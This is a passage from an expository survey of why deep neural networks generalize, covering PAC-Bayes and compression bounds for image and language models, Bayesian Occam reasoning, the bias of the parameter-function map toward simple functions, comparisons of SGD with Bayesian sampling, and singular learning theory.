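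### Image classifiers

Gintare Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained the first informative bound for a deep network in 2017. They looked for a spread of weights around a trained network that all gave low error. For a two-class version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they guaranteed an error below 16.1%. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) used compression instead. A trained network that fits in a small file has a short codeword, and the bound follows from the file's length. For ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, this gave an error bound of 96.5%, which the paper called "far from tight".

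Lotfi and colleagues compressed networks much further. They started from random weights and trained them only along a limited number of random directions. The starting weights and directions can be recreated from the random seed, so the file stores only how far the weights moved in each direction. They rounded those distances to a few levels and gave common levels shorter codes. Their best MNIST file took 0.38 kilobytes, about four lines of text. The table gives their bounds at 95% confidence.

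| Data | Error from guessing | Bound, prior fixed in advance | Bound, prior trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 90% | 32.8% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 90% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 99% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 99.9% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

When the CIFAR-10 labels were shuffled, no small compressed network could fit the data, and the error bound rose to 100%. Convolutional networks, which look for patterns among neighbouring pixels, normally compress better than plain networks of the same size, but they compressed worse once the pixels were shuffled. The bound depends on how well a network's design matches the structure of the images, which no measure based on capacity alone would show.

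The figures in the last column are much stronger than those in the column before it, but they explain less, because most of the learning happens before the bound is applied. Lotfi and colleagues train a network on part of the data, centre the prior on it, and apply the bound to the rest. Lotfi and colleagues point out that testing the first network on the remaining data would give about the same guarantee. Picard-Weibel and colleagues checked fourteen published results of this kind, and the simple test gave a better guarantee in thirteen. The table shows two of those thirteen and the exception.

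| Data | PAC-Bayes bound | Guarantee from a simple test | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional network | 1.55% | 1.20% | 1.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 16.7% | 15.6% | 14.9% |
| Electricity prices | 22.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

Newer methods avoid counting a network's weights. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) works with distributions over data instead. For an image classifier with 4.2 million weights and a measured error of 0.82%, it reports an upper bound of 8.78% on the true error, while a traditional bound based on the weights gives 947%. However, the method gets this bound by adding 8.70 percentage points to the training error, and it adds exactly the same amount for a network with about a fortieth as many weights. If it also added that amount for a network that had memorized random labels, the bound would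 be false. The method therefore needs to add more for such a network before its figures can explain anything.

### Language models

Language models predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Researchers measure the models' log loss in *nats*, using natural logarithms. Assigning equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 11 nats per token, and a good model's loss is around 2.

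The tokens in a text aren't independent, so the i.i.d. assumption fails. Treating whole documents as the training cases helps, but models have far more parameters than there are documents to learn from, and the compression needed for the bound ruins their predictions. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) instead bounds what the average loss would be if every context in the training text stayed fixed and only the next token were redrawn. This allows tokens to depend on earlier ones in any way, but the guarantee doesn't cover new contexts.

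Apart from any loss caused by the compression, their bound limits the gap to

C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C,

where V is the number of possible tokens and Σ measures how much the loss varies. C is the compressed length of the model, in nats, divided by the number of training tokens. Researchers who want the best model for a given amount of computation use about 20 training tokens per parameter. If rounding shrinks each parameter to 3 bits, C is about 1/9, and Finzi and colleagues put the total gap, including the loss from rounding, at about 1.8 nats. That nearly doubles a training loss of 2, but it is well below the 11 nats of guessing. They evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models, using 4 bits per parameter, and found that it improved as the models grew.

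*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a much shorter code, which describes how to retrain the model instead of listing its parameters. The sender and receiver start with identical copies of a "student" model. Only the sender has the "teacher" model, which learns from real text. At each step, the student generates many candidate batches of text using random numbers that both sides share. The sender selects one in a way that makes it a typical sample from the teacher, and transmits only its index. Both copies of the student then train on that batch, so they stay identical.

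If the teacher and student already agree, almost any candidate will do, so the message is tiny. Its length is roughly the KL divergence between the teacher and the student. The length of the full code therefore measures how much the student learned, regardless of how many parameters it has or how unpredictable the text is. The sender would need an impossibly long time to find the right candidates, but the bound requires only that the code exists, and its length is easy to estimate.

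For models with 20 training tokens per parameter, the code takes about 1 bit per parameter. Finzi's formula then gives a gap of about 0.7 nats. Qiu and colleagues report that their bounds are tighter than those from 4-bit rounding, even assuming the rounding doesn't raise the loss, and that the bounds tighten as models grow. Larger models also needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss. When they trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was tightest after about one pass. The code then grew faster than the training loss fell, as one would expect if the model were starting to memorize.

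*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies compression to a later stage of training, in which a model practises tasks with checkable answers. It compresses only the change in the weights since the earlier training. The resulting bounds are useful for the later stage, but they treat everything the model learned earlier as given, much like bounds that use a prior trained on part of the data.

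Most of these bounds cover a substitute for the network that people use. Dziugaite and Roy's bound covers a network that draws its weights at random, Finzi's covers a rounded model, and Qiu's covers the student but not the teacher. These substitutes may predict nearly as well as the originals, but if an original network can't be compressed without losing accuracy, the bound doesn't establish whether it generalizes for the same reason as its substitute.

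### How much the prior must already contain

Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the best possible guarantee depends only on how the prior's weight is spread over levels of training error. So a tight bound is possible only if the prior gives enough weight to hypotheses that turn out to fit the training data.

For MNIST, with 60,000 training images and 96.5% confidence, the prior must put more than about 5 × 10^−12 of its weight on hypotheses with a training error below 1.65% for Catoni's bound to guarantee an error below 1.5%. A prior that guesses each label independently gives such hypotheses far less weight, under 10^−50000.

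The requirement is looser for hypotheses that fit perfectly. By the zero-error bound, they need only about 10^−389 of the prior. A prior that sorts the images into 389 groups, each showing a single digit, and then labels each group at random would just meet this requirement, because it gets all the labels right with probability 10^−389. Such a prior contains a great deal of information about which images belong together, but none about which digit each group shows.

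Picard-Weibel and colleagues conclude that PAC-Bayes bounds often fail to explain why networks generalize. They give Lotfi's compression bounds more credit, because a preference for networks that compress to small files is a substantive hypothesis about what makes networks generalize, and the results show that it works. But they attribute that success to the idea of compression and not to the PAC-Bayes theorem, which applies equally to any other prior. This seems right, because the theorem turns a good prior into a guarantee but doesn't explain why favoring small files is a good prior for photographs.

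### Favouring theories that allow less

Bayesian model comparison favours a kind of simplicity without penalising length. Suppose we compare two theories of when a lake freezes. Under the first, ice forms once the freezing degree days pass a threshold, which can take 10 values. Under the second, ice forms on a night that is cold enough, calm enough and late enough in the year. Each of these three conditions has 10 possible settings, so the second theory contains 1,000 specific hypotheses.

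Someone with no reason to favour either theory gives each a prior probability of 1/2 and divides it evenly among that theory's hypotheses. Each hypothesis of the first theory then starts with a probability of 1/20 and each hypothesis of the second with 1/2,000, so a hypothesis of the first theory is 100 times as likely as one of the second. If the data rule out all but one hypothesis of each theory, the odds remain 100 to 1, and the first theory has a probability of 99%.

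In general, what matters is the *marginal likelihood*, the probability that a theory T gave to the data D before anyone saw them. Duersch and Catanach (2021), in *Parsimonious Inference*, write it as an integral, which for a list of hypotheses becomes

P(D|T) = Σ P(h|T) P(D|h).

Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's prior weight by its marginal likelihood. If every hypothesis makes definite predictions, the marginal likelihood is the share of the theory's weight on hypotheses that fit the data. Suppose two theories have equal priors, and one spreads its weight evenly over 10 hypotheses and the other over 1,000. After 50 winters, 1 of the 10 still fits, and so do 5 of the 1,000. The marginal likelihoods are 0.1 and 0.005, so the first theory is 20 times as likely as the second. If 100 of the 1,000 still fit, the theories would be equally likely. Flexibility therefore counts against a theory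 only when it reduces the share of the theory's weight on hypotheses that fit.

This share also appears as p in the zero-error bound. With half the prior on each theory, the first theory's surviving hypothesis has a weight of 0.05, and the second's five survivors have a total weight of 0.0025. At 95% confidence, the bound on the error is 12% for the first and 18% for the second. Wilson notes that a similar link holds more widely, so a model with a higher marginal likelihood tends to get a better guarantee. The bound works for any prior but assumes that winters are i.i.d. The Bayesian odds don't need that assumption, but they are only as reasonable as the prior.

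The Bayesian argument favours theories with few possibilities, even if those theories aren't simple. Like the Occam bound, it favours a short list whatever is on it, so a theory made up of ten random functions does as well as one made up of ten short formulas. In practice nobody gives half their prior to ten random functions, so the argument still works, but only because people's sense of which theories are worth considering keeps the complicated ones out.

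### Dividing up the theories

The result also depends on what counts as one theory. Someone could split the lake's second theory into 100 smaller ones, one for each combination of date and wind, with 10 temperatures in each. The hypotheses are the same as before, but they now belong to 101 theories with 10 hypotheses each. If all the theories get equal weight, so do all the hypotheses, and the first theory loses its advantage. Only one of its hypotheses survives the data, while five survive for the cold-night account, so the cold-night account is now five times as probable.

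*Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes*, a forum post that defends the Bayesian approach, raises this problem with an example from astronomy. Copernicus's and Ptolemy's systems could be two theories, or two versions of one theory on which planets move in circles. The post proposes dividing theories by the basic things they postulate, and tentatively suggests that any reasonable division would still narrow down our inferences a lot. It argues that this is better than Solomonoff induction because the length of a program depends on how someone words a theory, while the number of things a theory postulates is about the world.

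A commenter replied that for any account of what fundamentally exists, someone can design a universal machine on which theories based on it have short programs. Choosing how to divide theories would then be much like choosing a language for Solomonoff induction. The post's author accepts that nobody has yet turned the approach into a precise method.

Duersch and Catanach have a precise method, but it brings back the penalty on length. They write out each theory, including how it spreads its weight, as a string of symbols, and give shorter strings more weight. A theory is then penalized for both the length of its statement and its flexibility. This would give little weight to the ten random functions, which take a long string to write down. In one test they fitted polynomials of degree up to 20 to 12 points. Standard training bent the curve to pass close to individual points, while their method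 found much simpler curves, and its predictions became less certain outside the range of the data. They acknowledge that their results still depend on the choice of language.

### Wilson's case for flexible models

Wilson, a machine learning researcher who also worked on the compression bounds, argues that these old ideas already explain why deep learning generalizes. He recommends combining a class of hypotheses flexible enough to fit anything with what he calls a *soft inductive bias*, a preference for simpler hypotheses that rules none out. The learner then finds a simple hypothesis if the data are simple, but can still fit them if they aren't.

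His main illustration doesn't involve neural networks. Take a polynomial with many terms, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² and so on, and train it to minimise

error on the data + Σ γ^j w_j²,

with γ greater than 1. The penalty grows with the power of x, so the learner uses high powers only when low ones aren't enough. Wilson compared a 15th-degree polynomial trained this way with an ordinary 15th-degree polynomial and a quadratic. He used three problems of differing complexity and many sizes of training set, and the penalised polynomial matched or beat both of the others throughout. A 150th-degree version gave sensible curves for structured data and could also fit pure noise perfectly, so it behaves like the networks in the random-label experiment.

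In the same example, the marginal likelihood can favour a polynomial of any degree if the prior makes smaller coefficients more likely for higher powers. Many people think the marginal likelihood always penalises extra terms, and a standard textbook gives that impression by showing it select a polynomial of middling degree. Wilson traces that result to a prior that gives the coefficients of high powers the same expected size as those of low ones. A model's flexibility in the Bayesian sense depends on how widely it spreads its probability over possible data, and a model with a huge number of parameters can still spread it narrowly.

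Wilson is right that this answers Zhang and colleagues, who wrote that no one had found a precise measure by which such large networks are simple. Compressed length is such a measure. The learner doesn't have to use the prior in the bound. Someone can train a network any way they like, save it, and put the file size into the formula. The evidence is weaker than Wilson suggests, though. He cites the 16.6% for CIFAR-10 to show how tight the bounds can be, but that figure depends on a prior trained on part of the same data, and it rises to 58.2% with a prior fixed in advance.

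The polynomial example also doesn't address the hardest part of the problem, which is why networks often find compressible solutions without a term in the training objective that favors simplicity. Wilson added such a term for the polynomial. A PAC-Bayes bound can't explain why networks find these solutions without one, because the bound holds for every way of choosing Q. It applies after training, once someone has measured the file's length. Finzi and colleagues say their own argument "falls short of explaining why the complexity is low".

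Randomness in the training method doesn't seem to be the reason. Networks usually learn from small random batches of data, and many researchers thought this noise led them to solutions that generalize. But when Lotfi and colleagues trained on all the MNIST data at once, the bound was 11.2%, compared with 11.6% for random batches. Wilson suggests that solutions which generalize take up far more of the space of possible weights than solutions which overfit, so training is more likely to find one. He thinks this may also be why larger networks compress better, but calls that an open question. He also cites work by Goldblum and colleagues suggesting that the same preference suits many kinds of data.

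If Wilson is right about how much of the parameter space simple functions occupy, a network's bias toward them should be visible before training. One could check by setting the network's weights at random many times and recording which function each setting produces. The frequencies of these functions would form the network's own prior, and researchers have computed PAC-Bayes bounds from priors of this kind.

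## The bias of neural networks towards simple functions

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results, usually adds another adjustable number called a threshold term, and applies a fixed rule to the total. The common *ReLU* rule replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The weights and threshold terms determine which function the network computes. The *parameter-function map* takes each setting of these numbers to the function it produces.

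Many settings of a network's weights can produce the same function. Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis argued in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* that this is the main reason networks generalize. Accuracy on new cases depends only on the function, but training searches through weights, so a function that takes up a large share of the space of weights should be easy to find. For a small network, one can estimate these shares by sampling weights at random and counting how often each function appears. The shares amount to an implicit prior P(f) over functions.

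### One unit with seven inputs

The bias of the simplest networks can be worked out without an experiment. An example is a single unit with 7 yes-or-no inputs and no threshold term. It outputs 1 if the weights of the inputs that are on add up to more than zero, and 0 otherwise. Its weights are drawn from a symmetric distribution, so every combination of plus and minus signs is equally likely.

This unit has a probability of (1/2)^7, or 1/128, of outputting 0 for every input. Turning on one input by itself gives a total equal to that input's weight, so all seven weights must be negative. If they are, turning on several inputs also gives a negative total. If all 2^128 functions were equally likely, the probability would be 2^−128, or about 3 × 10^−39.

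In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, Chris Mingard, Joar Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that the number of inputs for which the unit outputs 1 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 127. This is because, once the sizes of the weights are fixed, each of the 128 combinations of signs gives a different number of such inputs. With two inputs and weights of sizes 2 and 1, for example, the signs ++, +−, −+ and −− give 3, 2, 1 and 0.

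So each number of 1s is equally likely, but some numbers are shared by many more functions than others. Only one function has no 1s, so it gets the full 1/128. The unit can compute seven functions with a single 1, and these get 1/896 each on average. Far more functions have around 64 1s, so each of these typically has a very low probability.

The comparison with 2^−128 is slightly unfair, because a single unit can compute at most 2^49 of the functions. But this limitation doesn't cause the bias. Adding ReLU layers greatly increases the number of functions a network can compute, and Mingard, Skalse and colleagues also prove that it never lowers the probability of the all-zero function below 1/128.

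The all-zero function is common because it only requires all seven weights to be negative, whatever their sizes. Complex functions typically need more conditions than simple ones, for instance that the third weight must outweigh the first and fifth together, and each condition removes part of the weight space. It is still a conjecture that complex conditions generally make a function rarer.

The bias can depend on details that look unimportant, such as whether the inputs are 0 and 1 or −1 and +1. With −1 and +1, flipping the sign of every input flips the sign of the weighted sum. A single unit without a threshold term then outputs 1 for half of its inputs, so it never produces the all-zero function. The bias returns quickly as the network gets more layers.

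### Ten billion random networks

Valle-Pérez and colleagues studied a network with 7 inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each, which can compute almost all of the 2^128 functions. They drew up to ten billion random settings of its weights and ranked the resulting functions by frequency. The function at rank r had a probability of about

P(r) = 1/(r ln 2^128) ≈ 1/(89r),

so the most common function appeared about 1% of the time, and the thousandth about once in 89,000 draws. This formula has no adjustable constants. If it holds all the way down, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but most of that is extrapolation, because ten billion draws can't reveal probabilities much below 10^−10. Using a different distribution for the weights hardly changed the curve.

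To find out whether the common functions were simple, they replaced Kolmogorov complexity with *Lempel-Ziv complexity*, which comes from a method for compressing files. Write the function's 128 outputs as a string of bits and read it from left to right, cutting it into words. Each word is the shortest stretch that hasn't already appeared. The string 010101... has only three words: 0, then 1, then everything else, which repeats earlier material. The complexity is

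K = log₂(n) × (average number of words reading forwards and backwards),

where n is the length of the string. For 128 bits, log₂(n) is 7, so 010101... has a complexity of 21. A string of coin tosses typically has about 20 words, for a complexity of about 140. Strings made up entirely of 0s or entirely of 1s get a value of 7 by definition.

This substitute is rough because the string depends on the order in which the inputs are listed. "Copy the first input" has a complexity of 21 and "copy the third input" has 28, although the two rules are equally simple. But the main result doesn't depend on such details. All the frequent functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, and the highest frequency at each level of complexity fell roughly exponentially as complexity increased, as Dingle and colleagues' bound for input–output maps predicts. Frequency was also related to the length of the shortest Boolean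 formula and to two measures of how easily a change in the input changes the output.

A similar pattern appeared in a four-layer convolutional network. Valle-Pérez and colleagues drew 250 random settings of its weights and recorded how each labelled 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. Here they measured complexity by the *critical sample ratio*, the share of images that a small change could move into the other class. Labellings with a low ratio were much more probable.

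### A guarantee from the network's own prior

These frequencies can serve as the prior in the PAC-Bayes bound for zero training error. Then p, the share of the prior that fits the data, is the probability that random weights label the whole training set correctly. Valle-Pérez and colleagues applied a slightly different version of the bound to image classifiers.

For 10,000 training images, p is far too small to find by sampling. But the outputs of an infinitely wide network with random weights follow a *Gaussian process*, a distribution with a formula that we can use to estimate p. The table shows the results for three collections of images, each divided into two classes.

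| Data | Network | Measured error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Convolutional | 2.3% | 13.4% |
| MNIST | Fully connected | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| FashionMNIST | Convolutional | 7.1% | 17.5% |
| FashionMNIST | Fully connected | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 32.0% | 48.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 34.1% | 51.8% |

Guessing gives an error of 50%, so the bounds for CIFAR-10 are nearly or completely useless. The bound of 13.4% for MNIST corresponds to a p of roughly 10^−620, which is far larger than the value of about 10^−3010 given by a prior in which each label is a coin toss. As the researchers replaced more of the labels with random ones, p fell and the bound rose along with the measured error. Zhang and colleagues had asked for this behaviour in a measure that explains generalization.

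However, the bounds are sensitive to the variance of the random weights. In trained networks, this variance was about a tenth of the value used for these calculations. With the smaller value, all the bounds were above 50%. Valle-Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that training might therefore favour better functions than random sampling does. The bounds also assume that training chooses among the weights that fit the data roughly in proportion to their prior probability, an assumption that needs separate evidence.

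### Does training find the same functions?

Networks normally learn by *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a small random batch of examples. An imaginary Bayesian learner would instead draw weights at random until the network fit all the training data. If the two methods produce the same functions about equally often, the parameter-function map explains most of the bias, and SGD mainly speeds up the search.

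Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Louis compared trained networks with a Bayesian learner in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* They trained networks to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 training images and 100 test images. Networks that fit the training data can still label the test images in 2^100 ways, or about 10^30. They trained a million networks from different starting weights and drew a million samples from the Gaussian process that stands in for the Bayesian learner.

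| | SGD | Bayesian sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Average test error | 1.88% | 1.61% |
| Share of results with a labeling that both methods found | 97.70% | 99.96% |

The two methods found 913 labelings in common, and a few dozen of these accounted for 90% of each method's results. Their probabilities under the two methods typically differed by less than a factor of ten, which is a small difference when the average labeling has a probability of 10^−30.

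Both methods were also strongly biased towards accurate labelings. More than half of the possible labelings get between 47 and 53 of the 100 test images wrong, and only about one in 10^25 gets three or fewer wrong. Yet both methods nearly always produced labelings with three or fewer errors, and these tended to be simple as measured by the critical sample ratio.

The match with Bayesian sampling was similar for other optimizers and for pictures of clothes, film reviews and a small set of radar measurements, but it wasn't exact. On the radar data, the Adam optimizer had an average error of 4.59%, against 5.41% for Bayesian sampling. An idealised form of gradient descent, with infinitely wide networks and infinitely small steps, missed labelings that made up about a third of SGD's results on the digits.

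This is strong evidence about the most common functions on small two-class tasks. The researchers couldn't compare the methods on rare functions, because SGD would almost never produce one. They also used the Gaussian process to represent the Bayesian learner, so the comparison doesn't cover everything a real network of limited width might learn.

### Weakening the bias on purpose

Networks that favour simple functions generalize well, but some other property might be the reason. Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025) by changing how strongly the networks favour simple functions.

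The test networks had 7 inputs and ten layers of 40 *tanh* units, which squeeze each total into the range from −1 to 1. The standard deviation of their initial weights ranged from 1 to 8. When the random weights are large, such networks enter a *chaotic* regime, in which small differences between two inputs grow from layer to layer. Similar inputs then often get different outputs, and the bias towards simple functions weakens. In ReLU networks, the size of the weights barely affects the bias.

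The researchers trained networks from both ends of this range on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no training errors, then tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, the networks with large initial weights made far more test errors than those with smaller ones. They usually learned functions more complex than the target, while the function the other networks learned most often was simpler than the target. On very complex targets, both kinds of network did badly.

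The chaotic networks still strongly preferred simple functions by ordinary standards, but not strongly enough. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function.

There are far more complex functions than simple ones, because each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions. If the probability of each function also halves with every bit, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. This is close to the result for the networks with small initial weights. Suppose instead that the probability falls only as 2^(−0.8K), where K is the complexity in bits. Then the functions at a level 100 bits higher are together 2^20, or about a million, times as likely, even though each one is much less likely than a simple function. The factor of 10^25 for the chaotic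 networks is about 2^83, which is much too small to offset the growth in the number of functions over a range of more than 100 bits.

In a further experiment, the researchers varied capacity by discarding all functions above a complexity limit and gradually raising that limit. Once the limit passed the complexity of the target, the error of a learner with no bias rose steadily, as frequentist bounds would suggest. The error of the strongly biased network hardly changed, because it seldom learned the more complex functions even when they were available.

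Large initial weights also change where gradient descent starts, so the experiment doesn't by itself separate the effect of the prior from that of the training method. To separate them, Mingard and colleagues predicted the outcome of training from the prior alone. They multiplied the prior probability of each level of complexity by (1 − ε)^m, the chance that a function with error ε fits m random training cases, taking ε from the most accurate functions at that level. The prediction captured the main differences between the two kinds of network and how these changed with the amount of data. This is much stronger evidence for the prior as the explanation than a correlation would be.

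They repeated the test with 1,000 training images from MNIST and 5,000 from CIFAR-10. Larger initial weights and more layers again led to more errors, and larger weights made random networks label the images in more complex ways. These networks were too large for the full calculation, so the explanation here relies on their similarity to the small case. The researchers also could not make the bias significantly stronger than normal, so the experiments don't show whether ordinary networks have the best amount of bias.

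### Why depth matters

Making ReLU networks deeper strengthens their bias towards functions that nearly always give the same output, as Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved for very wide networks. In *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* (2026), Thomas Fink obtained an exact result for a different kind of layered machine, in which each unit computes a randomly chosen Boolean function instead of a weighted sum.

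The smallest case has two inputs and three units. Two of the units each read both inputs, and the third reads those two units. Each unit can compute any of the 16 Boolean functions of two inputs, so there are 16^3 = 4,096 possible machines. If every function were equally common, 6% of the machines would always output "yes", but 680 of them (17%) do. With a third layer the figure is 25%, and with a fourth it is 31%.

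Extra layers have this effect because later layers can't recover information that an earlier layer has lost. If the outputs of both units in a layer stay the same whatever the input, so do the outputs of every layer above. Fink conjectures that repeatedly applying irreversible rules generally produces a bias towards simplicity.

For a machine with k inputs, Fink derives the probability of every function at every depth. As layers are added, the probability of each function that isn't constant approaches a curve proportional to 2^−I, where

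I = log₂(2^k + 1) + log₂ C(2^k, w).

Here w is the number of inputs for which the function outputs "yes", and C(2^k, w) is the number of functions with that many. The first term is the information needed to state w, and the second is the information needed to pick out one function among those with the same w. At a depth of around 2^k layers, or about 128 for k = 7, the constant functions start to dominate, and after that the bias is too strong to be useful. A follow-up, *Exact distribution of the output of a deep-layered machine* (2026), suggests that the structure that appears before this point may explain why large networks generalize.

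But I measures only how unevenly a function's outputs split between "yes" and "no". In the two-input machine, "copy the first input" and "exactly one input is on" each come from 168 of the 4,096 machines, because both output "yes" half the time. With seven inputs, "copy the third input" would have an I of about 131 bits, the same as a patternless table with 64 yeses. Fink's result therefore explains a preference for functions that give the same output for most inputs, but not a preference for short rules in general.

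Networks with weights do seem to have the second preference. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues sampled single units and found that, among functions with 64 ones, the seven most common were those that copy an input.

### What the optimizer adds

Researchers disagree about how much of a trained network's success is explained by the map from weights to functions. If SGD contributes little, other ways of finding weights that fit the data should work about as well. Chiang and colleagues tested this in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023) by drawing random weights until small networks fitted small training sets. These networks generalized about as well as those trained by gradient descent.

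In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) also used small training sets but reached a more mixed conclusion. Wider networks generalized better when trained with SGD, a benefit Peleg and Hein attribute to SGD rather than to the map. Deeper networks generalized worse in a similar way under both random sampling and SGD, which suggests that the map is the cause.

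One theoretical reason to expect SGD to resemble Bayesian sampling is that its random batches add noise to each step, as Smith and Le (2017) point out in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*. If this noise had the right strength, was equally strong in every direction and never changed, SGD could sample weights in proportion to their Bayesian probability. Its probability of ending up in a region of low error would then be proportional to the total evidence for that region. Real batches don't produce such uniform noise, so the argument makes a resemblance plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

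Training often includes a penalty on large weights, which could strengthen the bias towards simple functions that networks have without it. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that minimising the size of the weights is already a very strong prior for algorithmic simplicity.

Mingard and colleagues claim only to explain why networks with so much capacity generalize at all. They leave open why one good network does better than another, and they accept that SGD probably matters there. Training changes what the hidden units respond to, which researchers call *feature learning*, and the Gaussian processes in these comparisons don't do this. Mingard and colleagues think feature learning is likely to be important in explaining why networks outperform other methods on large datasets. They also think much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that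 the optimizer adds.

That division seems right for the small tasks, where random sampling and SGD give nearly the same error. It is less certain for large models. Nobody can randomly sample a large model's weights until the model fits the data, so nobody has directly measured how much the map contributes.

### Singular learning theory

Functions that are only close to the best one can also take up a large share of weight space. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed *singular learning theory*, which describes how much space these functions take up and how this affects a Bayesian learner.

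Suppose two models each have two parameters, a and b, between −1 and 1, and the correct output is always zero. The first model outputs a + bx, so it is exactly right only if both parameters are zero. The second outputs abx, so it is exactly right if either one is zero. If we allow a small error, about 0.008% of settings work for the first model (a² + b² ≤ 0.0001) and about 5.6% work for the second (a²b² ≤ 0.0001). Although the models have the same number of parameters, a random setting of the second is about 700 times as likely to be nearly right.

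In general, the share of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ when ε becomes small, ignoring logarithmic factors. The exponent λ is the *learning coefficient*. It is 1 for the first model and 1/2 for the second. After n examples, a Bayesian learner gives a region of weight space a weight of roughly

e^(−nL) × n^(−λ),

where L is the lowest average loss in the region. A region that fits slightly worse can therefore win at first if its λ is smaller. If its loss is 0.01 higher per example but its λ is 40 lower, it keeps the advantage until about 43,000 examples. Counting how often random networks compute each function doesn't give this information about how a learner's preference changes as data accumulate.

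Skalse, who worked on two of the studies above, argued in a 2023 LessWrong post, *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, that the theory doesn't explain why networks generalize. The theory describes what follows when many settings compute nearly the same function, but a full explanation must also show that the functions this favours suit the tasks people care about.

The 7-input network illustrates the force of this criticism. If we toss a coin once for each of the 128 inputs and always reverse the network's output for the inputs that came up heads, every region of weight space keeps its size and shape, and each new function has the same learning coefficient as the one it replaces. But the two constant functions become the random table of coin results and its reverse, so the altered network would learn those patternless functions easily and have difficulty learning "copy the third input".

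The bound of Dingle and colleagues avoids this problem because it requires the map itself to be simple, and describing the altered map takes an extra 128 random bits. Singular learning theory doesn't require a simple map. Researchers can still use it to study large networks, since they can estimate the learning coefficient around one trained network without counting how often random weights produce its function.

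### Networks without the bias

Ordinary networks have simple parameter-function maps, but this doesn't guarantee a strong bias towards simplicity, as the chaotic tanh networks show. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney and colleagues examined how a network's components affect the bias. They gave networks random weights and measured the complexity of the resulting functions in several ways, including how rapidly the output varied with the input and how well the output compressed.

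"Neural Redshift" concludes that neural networks have no inherent simplicity bias. The bias comes from common components such as ReLU units, residual connections (which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged), and layer normalization (which rescales the values within a layer). With other activation functions and suitable weights, a network can favour functions of almost any complexity. The claim that neural networks prefer simple functions therefore applies to the designs people commonly use, not to all neural networks.

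Transformers, the design behind most language models, inherit the bias from these components, according to Teney and colleagues. Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) had already tested transformers on Boolean functions in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*. They measured *sensitivity*, the average number of inputs that change the output when flipped one at a time. A constant function has a sensitivity of 0, and "copy the third input" has a sensitivity of 1.

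Transformers with random weights computed less sensitive functions than LSTMs, an older design for processing sequences, and the difference remained after training. Transformers generalized almost perfectly on functions that depend on only a few of their inputs, even when some training labels were wrong, while LSTMs fitted the wrong labels and did poorly on new cases.

However, a function with a short description can still have high sensitivity. The rule "output 1 if an odd number of inputs are on" needs only six connectives for seven inputs, but flipping any input changes the answer, so it has the highest possible sensitivity, 7. A learner with a bias towards low sensitivity would be slow to reach this rule, even though Solomonoff induction on an ordinary universal machine would give it much more weight than most functions.

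## Whether that bias matches real tasks

A bias towards simple functions helps a learner only when the function it needs is simple. Explaining a network's success with photographs or patient records therefore requires showing that those tasks need simple functions, as well as measuring the network's bias.

### What a match is worth

In the strongest form of the empirical account, ordinary networks strongly favour simple functions, and the tasks people give them have solutions that are simple in much the same sense. A network that fits its training data has therefore usually found a function close to the right one.

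For an ideal Bayesian learner, we can calculate how much a match between bias and task reduces prediction loss. Suppose the learner's prior P(f) is the frequency with which random weights produce each function f. It predicts the target's outputs for all 128 inputs, one at a time, and is given the right answer after each. Its log losses add up to exactly −log₂ P(f) for a target f. The thousandth most common function in the sampling experiment came up about once in 89,000 draws, so the learner's total loss on it would be about 16 bits. For a function with a probability of 2^−128, the total would be 128 bits, or one bit per input, which is no better than guessing.

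If tasks arise with frequencies Q(f), the average cost is

−Σ Q(f) log₂ P(f),

which is lowest when P is the same as Q. The best prior for a collection of tasks gives each function the share it has among those tasks. Simple functions deserve extra weight only if they come up more often.

### Networks as searches for programs

In the LessWrong post *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026), Zach Furman makes the bolder claim that training a network is a search for simple programs that explain the data. By a program, he means a procedure built from small steps that each use only a few inputs. On this view, training resembles Solomonoff induction, but it adjusts weights a little at a time instead of considering every program.

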